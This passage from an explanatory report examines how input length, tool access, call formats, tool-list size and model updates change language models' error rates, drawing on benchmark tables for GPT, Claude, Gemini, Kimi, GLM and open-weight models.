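| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.9 | 53.6 | 1.7 | 22.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.0 | 22.8 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.6 | 41.6 | 2.1 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.6 | 33.8 | 2.5 | 20.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.6 | 54.2 | 1.4 | 16.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.7 | 56.7 | 1.4 | 17.0 |

The GPT models give the clearest evidence of a real change. Their shortfall on shorter inputs stayed between 10.6 and 14.0 points, so a shifting baseline does not explain the fall in the ratio from 3.4 to 2.0. Huang and colleagues ran all three models at the same extra-high reasoning setting. Part of the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 may reflect a larger context window. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the added shortfall fell by about half, from 20.7 to 10.8 points, which is well outside the sampling error.

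From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the added shortfall also fell by about half, but the ratio rose because the baseline fell even more (the scale problem from the stroke example). Opus 4.6 had a larger window and a higher effort setting, so some of this improvement may not come from the model itself. The changes for Gemini are within sampling error. Kimi's ratio stayed at 1.4, so a customer who reused the old value would have been right.

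### Questions about documents

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) applied the database method to 35 models with downloadable weights. A program scored the answers against the database, so these results are true error rates. Of the 26 models tested at both 32K and 128K, 25 did worse at 128K. The exception was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that got about three-quarters of its answers wrong at both lengths. The median loss was 10.4 percentage points, and the largest was 28.3 points, for Llama 3.3 70B.

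Four families had neighbouring releases in the test:

| Model | Error rate at 32K | Error rate at 128K | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 2.6% | 12.6% | 4.8 |
| GLM 4.6 | 6.7% | 14.2% | 2.1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 13.6% | 16.8% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20.0% | 31.4% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.5% | 9.6% | 2.1 |
| MiniMax M2 | 4.8% | 10.7% | 2.3 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 4.0% | 14.4% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.2% | 57.9% | 1.9 |
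| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4% | 61.6% | 1.8 |

The two Llama models have almost the same multiplier, as they did for typing errors. MiniMax M2.1 made slightly fewer errors than M2 on short inputs but clearly more on long ones, so a customer who tested the update only at 32K would have missed the increase at 128K.

GLM's error rate rose with each release at both 32K and 128K tokens. Its multiplier fell from 4.8 to 2.1 to 1.2 because the rate rose proportionally faster at 32K, so the fall doesn't show growing resistance to long inputs. The trend also didn't predict error rates beyond 128K. At 200K, the error rate was 62.4% for GLM 4.6 and 42.9% for GLM 4.7, or 9.3 and 3.2 times their rates at 32K. GLM 4.7 lost less accuracy between 32K and 128K than any other model except the tiny Llama, but it then lost 26 points between 128K and 200K.

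Much of this collapse came from invented answers. Roig asked some questions about people or companies that appeared in none of the documents, so any specific answer was a fabrication. GLM 4.6 fabricated answers to 7% of these and similar trap questions at 32K, 14% at 128K and 72% at 200K. Longer contexts increase fabrication less reliably than they increase errors overall, since the fabrication rate fell between 32K and 128K for seven of the 26 models.

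Error rates rose most on questions that combine several documents. For Qwen3 Coder 480B, increasing the context from 32K to 200K tokens multiplied the error rate by 2.6 on questions about a single document and by 5.7 on questions that drew on several. An analyst who used one figure for all long-context work would overestimate errors in looking up a clause and underestimate them in adding up payments across several documents.

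The software that runs a model can also distort the curve. Hardware generally made little difference, and the mean gap between Nvidia and AMD machines at 32K was 0.6 points. DeepSeek V3.1 was an exception. On the AMD machines, at temperature 0, it fabricated answers to 14.4% of the trap questions at 32K but only 7.7% at 128K. On the Nvidia machines, the rate at 32K was 6.4%. Roig suspects that the cause was the serving software, which was about two months newer on the Nvidia machines.

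For each context length, Roig reports each model's accuracy at whichever temperature and hardware gave the best result, which slightly raises all the scores. He also works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI systems to businesses, although he has released the raw outputs for others to check.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), a test of long inputs, shows how much the effect of input length can change in a single model update. The model receives a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, for example for a poem about a given topic. It must then reproduce one particular answer, such as the fourth poem, so it has to count near-identical items rather than just find one that stands out. The hardest version has eight of these items, called "needles". The score is the mean *match ratio*, which measures how closely the model's text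 matches the right answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports MRCR scores for two length ranges: 128K to 256K tokens (called 256K) and 524K to 1,024K tokens (called 1M). With up to 64K tokens of thinking, Opus 4.6 scored 91.9% at 256K and 78.3% at 1M. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from a smaller product line, scored 10.8% at 256K and 18.5% at 1M. For the next release, Opus 4.7, both *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* and AllThings.How report 59.2% at 256K and 32.2% at 1M.

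| Model and setting | Shortfall at 256K | Shortfall at 1M | Ratio | Added points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 64K thinking | 89.2 | 81.5 | 0.9 | −7.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 64K thinking | 8.1 | 21.7 | 2.7 | 13.6 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 7.0 | 24.0 | 3.4 | 17.0 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.8 | 67.8 | 1.7 | 27.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high thinking | 54.6 | 75.5 | 1.4 | 20.9 | 2.6 |
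| Gemini 3 Flash, high thinking | 41.5 | 67.4 | 1.6 | 25.9 | 2.9 |

Opus 4.7 scores far worse than Opus 4.6 at both 256K and 1M, and its score drops by twice as many points from 256K to 1M. Yet the ratio of the 1M shortfall to the 256K shortfall fell from 2.7 to 1.7, which on its own would suggest that the new release handles length better. Applying the old ratio to Opus 4.7's shortfall at 256K would predict a shortfall of 109% at 1M, which is impossible.

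The odds ratio, which is the odds of failure at 1M divided by the odds at 256K, carried over much better. It was 3.1 for both releases. Applying the Opus 4.6 ratio to Opus 4.7 predicts a shortfall of 68%, almost exactly the reported value. This may be luck, because the ratio for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort was 4.2, which would have predicted 74%. In the *ATLAS* results above, the ratio also changed between GPT releases, from 5.2 for GPT-5.2 to 2.3 for GPT-5.5.

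A shortfall in match ratio is also not an error rate, because the same mean can describe different patterns of error. A mean of 90% could come from nine perfect answers and one worthless one, or from ten answers that were all slightly wrong. A model that reproduces the wrong poem still gets some credit for whatever the two poems have in common, but a hospital that needs the fourth blood test and receives the third would count that as a complete failure. The true error rate could therefore be considerably higher than the shortfall.

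Sonnet 4.5 did better on the longer inputs, but this is poor evidence that length can help. It failed so badly at both lengths that the difference could easily come from chance or from partial credit.

### Why did the score fall?

One explanation is that Opus 4.7 thinks less. The blogger thezvi's understanding, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, is that Opus 4.6 reached its score with a very large thinking budget, which Opus 4.7 does not support. Anthropic replaced fixed budgets in Opus 4.7 with adaptive thinking, in which the model sets how much it thinks.

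This is plausible, but adaptive thinking cannot be the whole cause. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking at maximum effort, and it scored 93.0% at 256K and 76.0% at 1M, about the same as with the fixed budget. If thinking is responsible, Opus 4.7 must think less on these questions than Opus 4.6 did, or benefit less from it. Running Opus 4.6 with progressively smaller budgets would show whether less thinking alone could lower its score to 59%.

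Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who posts as bcherny, objects to MRCR because it stacks up distractors to trick the model, which "isn't how people actually use long context". He says Anthropic is phasing the test out but kept it in the system card for scientific honesty. He prefers GraphWalks, which tests reasoning over a large graph, and says Opus 4.7 does very well on long code. He doesn't dispute that the drop happened, but his argument bears on how much it matters. Some real work resembles MRCR, such as finding the third of five nearly identical drafts of a contract. Customers who do such work have good reason to keep the test, even if most others can ignore it.

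The unit of length also changed, because Opus 4.7 splits text into tokens differently. The same text can take up to 1.35 times as many tokens, according to Anthropic's release announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*. A text of 256K tokens for Opus 4.6 could therefore be nearly 346K tokens for Opus 4.7, and a full window of 1M tokens could hold about a quarter less text. This might have contributed to the drop at 1M, where some problems were already too long for the public version of Opus 4.6. It can't have caused the drop at 256K by pushing inputs over the limit, because 346K tokens still fit easily. Comparisons between releases should use the same text or measure length in words or characters.

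Published MRCR scores for GPT, by contrast, rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored 79.3% at 256K, according to thezvi. For GPT-5.2, Context Arena measured 63.9% and OpenAI reported 70.0%. Those two scores for the same model differ by about six points, so small differences between releases mean little unless the same tester measured both.

### GraphWalks and changing yardsticks

GraphWalks fills the input with a list of connections between nodes that have meaningless names. The model has to list either every node exactly a given number of steps from a starting node (breadth-first search) or every node that points directly to a given node (the parents task). The F1 score combines the share of listed nodes that are correct with the share of correct nodes that the model listed.

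Half the problems in the set have 256K tokens and half have 1,024K. Anthropic reports one score for the whole set and another for the shorter half. On the parents task, Opus 4.6 scored 95.1% on the shorter half and 71.1% on the whole set, which implies about 47% on the longer half. Its shortfall from 100% therefore grew from about 5 points to 53, a ratio of nearly 11. On breadth-first search, the ratio is only 2.1. The model, the lengths and the kind of graph are the same for both tasks, so a single multiplier doesn't fit even GraphWalks at 1M.

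The ranking of the two tasks carried over between models, but the ratios did not. For Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was about 4.2 on the parents task and 1.7 on breadth-first search.

Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 here. Thezvi gives its scores for 256K to 1M tokens as 58.6% on breadth-first search and 76.5% on the parents task, compared with 41.2% and 71.1% for Opus 4.6 on what appears to be the same mix of lengths. The same update raised scores on one long-input test and sharply lowered them on another. Because each score combines results from different lengths, it can't be used to tell whether Opus 4.7 loses less accuracy as inputs grow or is better at graphs of any size.

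Scores from different developers may not be comparable even on GraphWalks. The public scoring rule gives no credit to a model that correctly answers that no nodes match, so Anthropic changed it. Anthropic also reworded the breadth-first task, because some models listed all nodes up to the given distance instead of only those exactly at it. A developer using the original version would get different scores for the same model.

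The choice of test also keeps changing. The system card for Opus 4.7 included both MRCR and GraphWalks, but the card for Opus 4.8 listed only GraphWalks under long context. Cherny had said that future system cards would keep GraphWalks, but the card for Opus 5 listed only ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, under that heading. Outsiders therefore can't use one published test to track the effect of length from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. Customers who need that comparison have to run their own anchor set.

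### What might be common to all models

Nearly all models get worse as inputs grow, which suggests a shared cause. *Context Rot*, a 2025 study by the company Chroma, also reported that 18 models became less reliable with longer inputs, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells a database for finding short relevant passages, so it benefits if customers believe that long inputs work badly, but its result agrees with those of *ATLAS* and Roig.

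One possible cause of long-context degradation is *position bias*, a tendency to use information in some parts of the input better than in others. In the "lost in the middle" pattern, a model is most accurate when the answer is near the beginning or end of the input, so a graph of accuracy against position is U-shaped. A longer input has a larger middle where the model can miss the answer.

Theorists disagree about the source of the bias. Some argue that the network's design creates it before any training. In most language models, the earliest tokens influence every later step because each token can draw only on the tokens before it, and the last tokens are closest to the answer. Others argue that the bias is a sensible adaptation to training, because recalling anything from the whole passage helps the model predict some training text, while attending to the last few sentences helps it predict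 other text.

If the design is responsible, the bias should appear in every model with that design, and a new release should keep it unless the developer changes the design or trains hard against the bias. If training is responsible, a new mix of training text could weaken the bias or move it. Either explanation could account for why almost all models get worse as the context gets longer, but without further assumptions, neither accounts for why MiniMax M2.1 lost almost twice as many points as M2, or why Opus 4.7 fell so far behind Opus 4.6 on MRCR while improving on GraphWalks.

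The choice of test should also take position into account. If a hospital's software puts a patient's newest message at the end of a long record, a length multiplier from a benchmark that scatters the answers evenly could be too high for questions about that message and too low for questions about an allergy noted halfway through. The hospital could place the same fact at the beginning, middle and end of the same records and test the old and new releases on them. If the two models differ mainly in the middle, the change lies in position bias. If they differ equally everywhere, the cause is more likely to be something else, such as the amount of thinking or the number of similar items. Tool descriptions also lengthen the prompt, so giving a model many tools may cause some of the same problems.

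## Matched experiments on tool use

Giving a model tools can remove almost all of its errors or double them. Whether errors rise or fall depends mostly on the task and on what the tools return. The size of the change depends heavily on how often the model uses the tools, which can vary with the wording of the prompt. When researchers average over many tasks, however, tools can change the error rate by a surprisingly similar factor from one model to the next.

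### What "with tools" includes

A *tool* is a program that a model can run, such as a calculator or a search engine. Adding tools to a test changes at least five things. The prompt gains a description of the tools, and the model has to decide whether to call one. If it does, it has to write the call in a format that the software recognises. The result it receives may be wrong or incomplete. Finally, a stopping rule ends the exchange, for example after six calls or when the model has used up its tokens. Each change can raise or lower the error rate, and models can differ in how they handle each one.

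*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3 8B has to count the non-hydrogen atoms in a molecule and has a tool that does this. Under four of five wordings of the question, the model calls the tool and answers correctly. Under the fifth, which shows the molecule before the question, it counts the atoms in prose until it runs out of tokens, and gets the answer wrong. When the prompt already contains the tool's result, the model answers correctly under all five wordings, so it can evidently use the result even under the wording where it doesn't call the tool.

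### Separating the steps

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The questions covered molecules, graphs, written music, financial tables and mathematics, each with five wordings. In the main tool condition, a model called a tool by writing a line of plain text. The researchers compared this with several control conditions:

- *Reasoning*: the model writes out its reasoning but has no tools.
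- *Supplied report*: the prompt contains the tool's result, so the model has nothing to call.
- *Constant tools*: the description and procedure are unchanged, but every tool answers "no information".

The difference between reasoning and constant tools indicates how much the procedure of calling tools hurts performance, and the difference between constant and working tools indicates how much the information from the tools helps. These effects aren't perfectly separated, because some models kept calling the constant tools until they hit the limit.

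Dividing the error rate with tools by the error rate with reasoning alone gives these multipliers:

| Model | Molecules | Graphs | Music | Tables | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.72 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.73 | 1.59 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.34 | 0.93 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 2.08 | 1.39 |
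| Qwen3 30B | Below 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 1.15 | 1.80 |

The direction of the effect carried over between models in four of the five domains. Tools helped every model with molecules, graphs and music, and harmed every model with tables. In mathematics, the direction depended on the model, but the evidence that tools helped any model is weak. Gemma's multiplier of 0.93 reflects a gain of only one percentage point. Qwen3 30B's multiplier of 1.80 is also uncertain, because the model's accuracy changed by six points when the researchers reran it at a different numerical precision.

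The size of the effect carried over well only in music, where the error-rate multipliers ranged from 0.74 to 0.83. In molecules, applying Phi-4's multiplier to Gemma would have given a predicted error rate of about 27%, but the actual rate was 2%.

The difference between domains comes largely from what the tools return. The molecule and graph tools return the answer itself, while the table and mathematics tools return values that the model still has to combine. With the latter, the tool-use procedure often lowers accuracy more than the returned information raises it. Llama's accuracy on tables was 55% with reasoning, 19% with empty tools and 22% with working ones, so working tools recovered only 3 of the 36 percentage points lost with empty tools. Gemma's accuracy fell from 71% to 29% with empty tools but recovered to 61% with working ones.

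Removing some of the tools can reverse the effect, even with the same model and questions. With all six graph tools, the multipliers were 0.30 for Qwen3 8B, 0.80 for Phi-4 and 0.68 for Llama. With only the two tools that return intermediate facts, such as a node's neighbours, they rose to about 1.3, 1.8 and 1.6. A tool's accuracy also matters. The tool for identifying a piece's musical key was right on only 63% of the questions about key, and the models did 4 to 10 points worse on those questions with tools than when they answered directly.

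### How often the model calls

A model's accuracy with tools depends on how often it calls one:

accuracy = a₀ + c × (a₁ − a₀)

Here c is the *call frequency*, the share of episodes (attempts at a question) that contain at least one call. Accuracy is a₁ in episodes with a call and a₀ in episodes without one. The equation is always true because it averages these two accuracies, weighted by the share of each kind of episode.

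Phi-4, for example, called a tool in half of its episodes on molecules. Models that called a tool in this domain were right 97% to 100% of the time, so suppose that a₁ is 0.98 and that a₀ is 0.52, Phi-4's accuracy when it answers directly. Its accuracy with tools should then be 0.52 + 0.50 × (0.98 − 0.52), or 0.75, which is the measured value.

Phi-4's call frequency varied by 27 points across the five wordings. Multiplying this by the gap of 0.46 gives a change of about 12 points in accuracy, which would move Phi-4's multiplier by about 0.3. Its multiplier of 0.58 is therefore an average over wordings with quite different effects.

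The equation can't show what would happen if the model called the tool more often, because a model may choose to call on questions that differ from the rest. The gap between a₁ and a₀ therefore isn't necessarily the benefit of a call. Scores with the report supplied in the prompt are better evidence of that benefit. In that condition, all six models, including Phi-4, scored between 98% and 100% on molecules, so the ability to use a result carried over almost perfectly even though the tendency to request one did not.

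Tools also made comparisons between models less stable. In molecules, the difference between two models had a median spread across wordings of 17 points with tools and 2 points with the result supplied. Arbitrary wording changes affect models even without tools, but with tools they could also affect whether a model made the call.

Wordings that asked for only the answer tended to reduce calls the most. Under one such wording, Qwen2.5 72B, a larger model in a supplementary test, called a tool in at most 3% of episodes, compared with at least 61% under each of the others. Without the instruction about the output, it called a tool under every wording. But no wording led to few calls from every model. The six models' rankings of the wordings by call frequency had a Kendall's W of at most 0.13, below the 0.17 expected from random rankings. A risk model that multiplies one factor for prompt wording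 by another for tool access would not capture this interaction.

Reasoning settings also affect tool use. Qwen3 8B called a tool in 84% of molecule episodes with its thinking mode off, but in only 12% with it on. A release that changes the default setting could therefore change how often the model uses its tools, even if the customer doesn't change the tools.

### The same model with another interface

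Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rewrote the description of the molecule tools twice. Phi-4's call frequency was 50% with the original description, 94% with the second and 64% with the third. If its accuracy with a call and its accuracy without one both stayed the same, the second description would cut its multiplier from 0.58 to about 0.11. Changing a few lines of the prompt would then shift the multiplier by as much as the difference between Phi-4 and Llama in the table.

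The researchers also tried the *native interface*, the structured format for tool calls built into a model's own prompt template. Under the plain-text procedure, tools had widened the wording spread in 10 of 12 molecule comparisons among three models. Under the native interface, they detected no widening in any of the 12. They also detected none with the second description, although they tested it on a slightly different group of models. Failing to detect widening doesn't prove that the spreads were equal, but the drop from 10 comparisons to none is too large to ignore.

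The native interface had mixed effects. It raised Mistral's accuracy on tables from 46% to 63%, which lowers Mistral's multiplier from 2.1 to 1.4. But how often Mistral called the tool on tables then ranged from 28% to 90% depending on the wording, a wider range than under the plain-text procedure. Qwen3 8B became much less consistent in mathematics. The multiplier depends on the interface as well as the model, just as it depends on the scoring software.

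Newer or larger models may call tools more consistently. In the Qwen3 series, how often the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters called tools depended on the wording, while those with 14 billion or more called them almost every time. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Qwen2.5 72B, from the previous generation, was the least consistent of all.

### Call formats

Most services require a model to write its tool calls in JSON, a structured data format. Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, tested an alternative in which the model lists every tool by name and writes "yes" or "no" beside it. Ten models had to choose the right tools for 32 messages to a customer service agent or a mental health assistant, with two versions of each prompt and five attempts. The alternative raised average accuracy from 69.1% to 87.5%, which multiplied the error rate by 0.40.

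Every model improved, but by very different amounts. The multiplier was 0.17 for Kimi K2, 0.25 for DeepSeek V3, 0.40 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.56 for GPT-5 and 0.65 for Llama 4 Maverick. On the same assumptions as for typing errors, the 95% prediction interval for a new model would run from about 0.05 to 0.80. The new format would therefore probably help a new model, but it is hard to predict how much.

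The comparison also changes two things at once, because the yes-or-no format makes tool selection a separate step. One of the reworded JSON prompts mistakenly used the website tool's description for the tool that recalls an earlier conversation, which puts JSON at a disadvantage. This mistake can't explain the whole result, since the gain was even larger with the original prompts. Kimi K2's very low JSON score, 39.7%, might be partly due to the company hosting the model. The tools took no arguments, so the test doesn't cover filling in values such as a date or an account number.

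Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared JSON with *programmatic* calls, in which the model writes a short Python script that calls the tools. They gave both formats to 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models on 309 tasks from a standard benchmark of tool calling. Because the models include several successive releases, the results show how the effect of the format changed over time:

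| Model | Error rate with JSON | Error rate with code | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 45.0% | 2.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.1% | 37.9% | 2.09 |
| GPT-5 | 28.5% | 23.9% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.7% | 18.1% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 17.2% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.6% | 12.3% | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.1% | 12.6% | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.5% | 13.9% | 0.90 |

Code doubled the error rate of GPT-4.1 but lowered that of GPT-5 and later full-size GPT models. The older models wrote a backslash and the letter n where the script needed a line break, so any script longer than one line failed. Patel and colleagues conclude that the benefit of code depends on a model's generation. This fits the full-size models, but GPT-5.4 mini came out seven months after GPT-5 and still had the fault, and code multiplied its error rate by 2.2. For a customer who moved from GPT-5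 to GPT-5.4 mini to save money, code would have gone from slightly lowering the error rate to more than doubling it.

Part of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain comes from its poor baseline. It made more errors with JSON than GPT-4o did, and its error rate with code was about the same as GPT-4o's with JSON. The Claude multipliers are all below 1, and the differences between them could easily be noise, since each error rate is uncertain by about four percentage points.

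The benefit of code also depends on the task. In a separate test of 52 tasks in which one call feeds into the next, code raised Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate from 11.5% to 26.9% but lowered Sonnet 5's from 19.2% to 3.8%. Some effects appear at a threshold instead of growing steadily. With JSON, Sonnet 5 made every required call when a task needed up to 70 at once, but never when a task needed 100. A multiplier measured on tasks with ten calls would not predict that failure. GPT-5.6 Sol had no such limit in the range tested.

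All of these tools returned only the arguments they received. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model writes the right calls, which is only part of completing a real task.

### How many tools to offer

Every extra tool lengthens the prompt and gives the model another wrong option. *HumanMCP* (Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by giving three small commercial models the same 500 requests with 10, 50 or 100 tools to choose from, one of which was correct each time.

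| Model | Error rate with 10 tools | Error rate with 100 tools | Added points | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.8% | 11.8% | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.2% | 11.4% | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 11.8% | 10.2 | 7.4 |

The added error was almost the same for all three models, although they come from different developers. The multipliers vary more, mostly because of noise in the baseline, where each model made only 8 to 11 errors. Two more errors by Gemini with 10 tools would have lowered its multiplier from 7.4 to 5.9.

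The close agreement may come from the design of the test. Only one tool counted as correct, but a list of 100 tools is more likely than a list of 10 to include another that also suits a vague request. Any company's model would be marked wrong for choosing that other tool. If this is the cause, the test design accounts for part of the effect, which would be smaller for tools with clearly separate purposes.

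The number of tools did not have a steady effect either. Gemini's accuracy was 88.2% with 100 tools and 87.4% with 500, but fell to 65% with 2,000.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. *ToolDreamer* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 performed fairly consistently with 10 to 128 tools, and Qwen3 with up to about 50, which filled its context window. GPT-4.1 had room for more than 128 tools, but the API did not accept more.

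Patel and colleagues compared prompts containing only the relevant tools with prompts containing 128 tools. With JSON calls, accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average, and the changes for individual models ranged from a loss of 9.7 points to a gain of 6.5. Each condition had only 31 tasks, so one task is worth 3.2 points and the largest loss amounts to three tasks. With programmatic calls, the changes ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 35.5. The largest gains came from models that had done badly with the short list, including all three with the line-break fault, so they are weak evidence that irrelevant tools help.

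The third way of delivering the tools, which required the models to find them in a file system, had a much more consistent effect. All 14 models did worse, by 32 points on average, when given 128 tools instead of only the relevant ones. The direction of the effect carried over across models, but its size varied from about 10 to 55 points.

Two further studies found that the direction of the effect depends on the model or the task. In *InData* (2025), which tests multi-step data analysis, large models did better with all 100 tools than with only those used in a known solution, possibly because they used the extra tools to find other routes to the answer. Small models did worse with the full set. xLAM-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had an accuracy of 11.1% on easy questions with all the tools and 42.8% with only those in the known solution.

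*TRACER* (2026) describes a program that picks a few relevant tools for each step. On its main test, GPT-5.4 was 4.7 points more accurate at choosing tools when it saw five selected tools instead of all 128. On a banking test, the same model scored at least 3.4 points higher with the full list. A shorter list helps only if it contains the right tool, so the quality of the selection is also part of the operating condition.

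### Tools across releases

There is less evidence about how the effect of tools changes between model releases than about how the effect of prompts does. Tests of tool-using agents often don't include a condition without tools, and a fair comparison also has to keep the interface fixed.

*OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few matched comparisons across model generations. The team built a *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools, for questions about images, with nine tools including object detection, web search and a coding agent. They ran several models with and without it on 22 benchmarks. As for *ATLAS*, the table gives average shortfalls instead of error rates.

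| Model | Shortfall without tools | Shortfall with tools | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.6 | 44.4 | 0.80 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 54.2 | 43.5 | 0.80 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.3 | 35.7 | 0.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.7 | 29.8 | 0.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.6 | 33.9 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 65.8 | 54.6 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 61.7 | 49.1 | 0.80 |

These ratios are very close, even though the models differ greatly in ability. Under the same assumptions as before, the prediction interval for a new model would be about 0.71 to 0.86. This is probably too narrow, because four of the seven models come from OpenAI, but would still be precise enough for many risk models.

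The ratio changed more on individual benchmarks than it did on average. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Sol, it rose from 0.67 to 0.89 on CountQA, which tests counting objects in pictures. It fell from 0.94 to 0.59 on SimpleVQA, which tests factual knowledge, and stayed at about 0.5 on MindCube, which tests spatial reasoning. GPT-6 Sol counts much better than GPT-5 without tools, so tools have fewer counting errors left to remove. On most of the search benchmarks, it gains more from tools than GPT-5 does. These changes partly cancel out, so the average would mislead a customer who only wanted to count objects. Zhou and colleagues ran each GPT model only once, so some of the change is noise. Several versions of GPT-5 also came out between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Sol.

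The stability also holds only for this harness. Three harnesses that all count as "with tools" gave different ratios for GPT-6 Luna at medium reasoning effort: 0.80 with OpenVLHarness, 1.00 with a rival called Visual Sketchpad, and 1.04 with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenVLHarness therefore removed a fifth of the model's shortfall, and the other two removed almost none. The researchers had turned off web search in Codex so that it couldn't look up the benchmark answers, which puts it at a disadvantage on questions that need a search. Codex's ratio also depended on the reasoning effort, falling from 1.13 at the lowest setting to 0.99 at the highest.

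A favourable ratio can also hide new errors. GPT-6 Astra answered 2,336 of 23,700 questions correctly only with the tools, but it answered 700 correctly only without them. Some answers would have changed even between two runs with the same setup, so the tools did not cause all 700 errors. An analyst should still examine these errors separately, because a wrong answer based on a bad search result may be harder for a user to spot than a wrong guess.

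A multiplier for tool access makes no sense for tasks that every model would fail without tools. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks like these, such as collecting homework from emails, running the code and entering the grades in a course website. Each task comes with 28 to 128 tools. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 29.9% of the tasks and Sonnet 4.5 completed 38.6%. The useful baseline for such work is the model with its normal tools and interface, and the conditions worth measuring are changes to that set-up, such as a missing tool, a longer tool list or another call format.

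## Before-and-after studies of deployed services

Developers can change a deployed service by replacing the model, its default settings or the software around it. Comparisons before and after such changes show that the effects of operating conditions on error rates have changed in real use, sometimes within three months. They are much weaker evidence of why, because developers often change several things at once and outsiders see only the combined result.

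### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Another was to count the "happy" numbers in each of 500 short intervals. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. The models did each task with and without an instruction to think step by step.

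With that instruction, GPT-4's accuracy on the prime-number test fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The effect of the instruction itself changed just as much:

| Version | Primes: error rate without instruction | With instruction | Multiplier | Happy numbers: error rate without instruction | With instruction | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 40.4% | 16.0% | 0.40 | 73.0% | 16.4% | 0.22 |
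| GPT-4, June | 49.0% | 48.9% | 1.00 | 68.0% | 64.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 49.5% | 50.4% | 1.02 | 67.8% | 69.4% | 1.02 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 39.6% | 23.8% | 0.60 | 72.4% | 51.8% | 0.72 |

Applying GPT-4's March multiplier for step-by-step instructions on primes to its June baseline predicts an error rate of 19%, but the actual rate was 49%. The June version did not follow the instruction, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Step-by-step instructions also do little for newer models that reason anyway, but that does not explain this result, since without the instruction the June version did no better on primes than the March version. GPT-3.5 followed the instruction in both months, but in March it tended to write "No" first and reason afterwards, so its recorded answer could be wrong even when its reasoning was right.

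These answers show how the effect changed but not what OpenAI did to change it. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general, but this is more a description of the behaviour than an explanation.

### A lost ability or a changed habit?

The first version of the study used only the 500 primes. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the right answer was always yes. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the update had changed which answer GPT-4 usually gave, and that all the versions were equally bad at telling primes from composites.

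Chen and colleagues' revised test, which added 500 composites, only partly supports this. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on it. The June version scored about that, but the March version scored 84%. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about 95% of composites have such a factor. The March version could evidently recognise many of these easy cases, such as even numbers.

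A change in which answer a model tends to give matters to a risk analyst even if the model's ability is intact, but its effect on the error rate depends on the mix of cases. Switching from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite" raises the error rate from 0% to 100% if every number is prime, and leaves it at 50% if half of them are. Similarly, an update that made a hospital's model more likely to label messages urgent could raise the error rate in a clinic with few emergencies and lower it in one with many.

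### Formats, attacks and combined instructions

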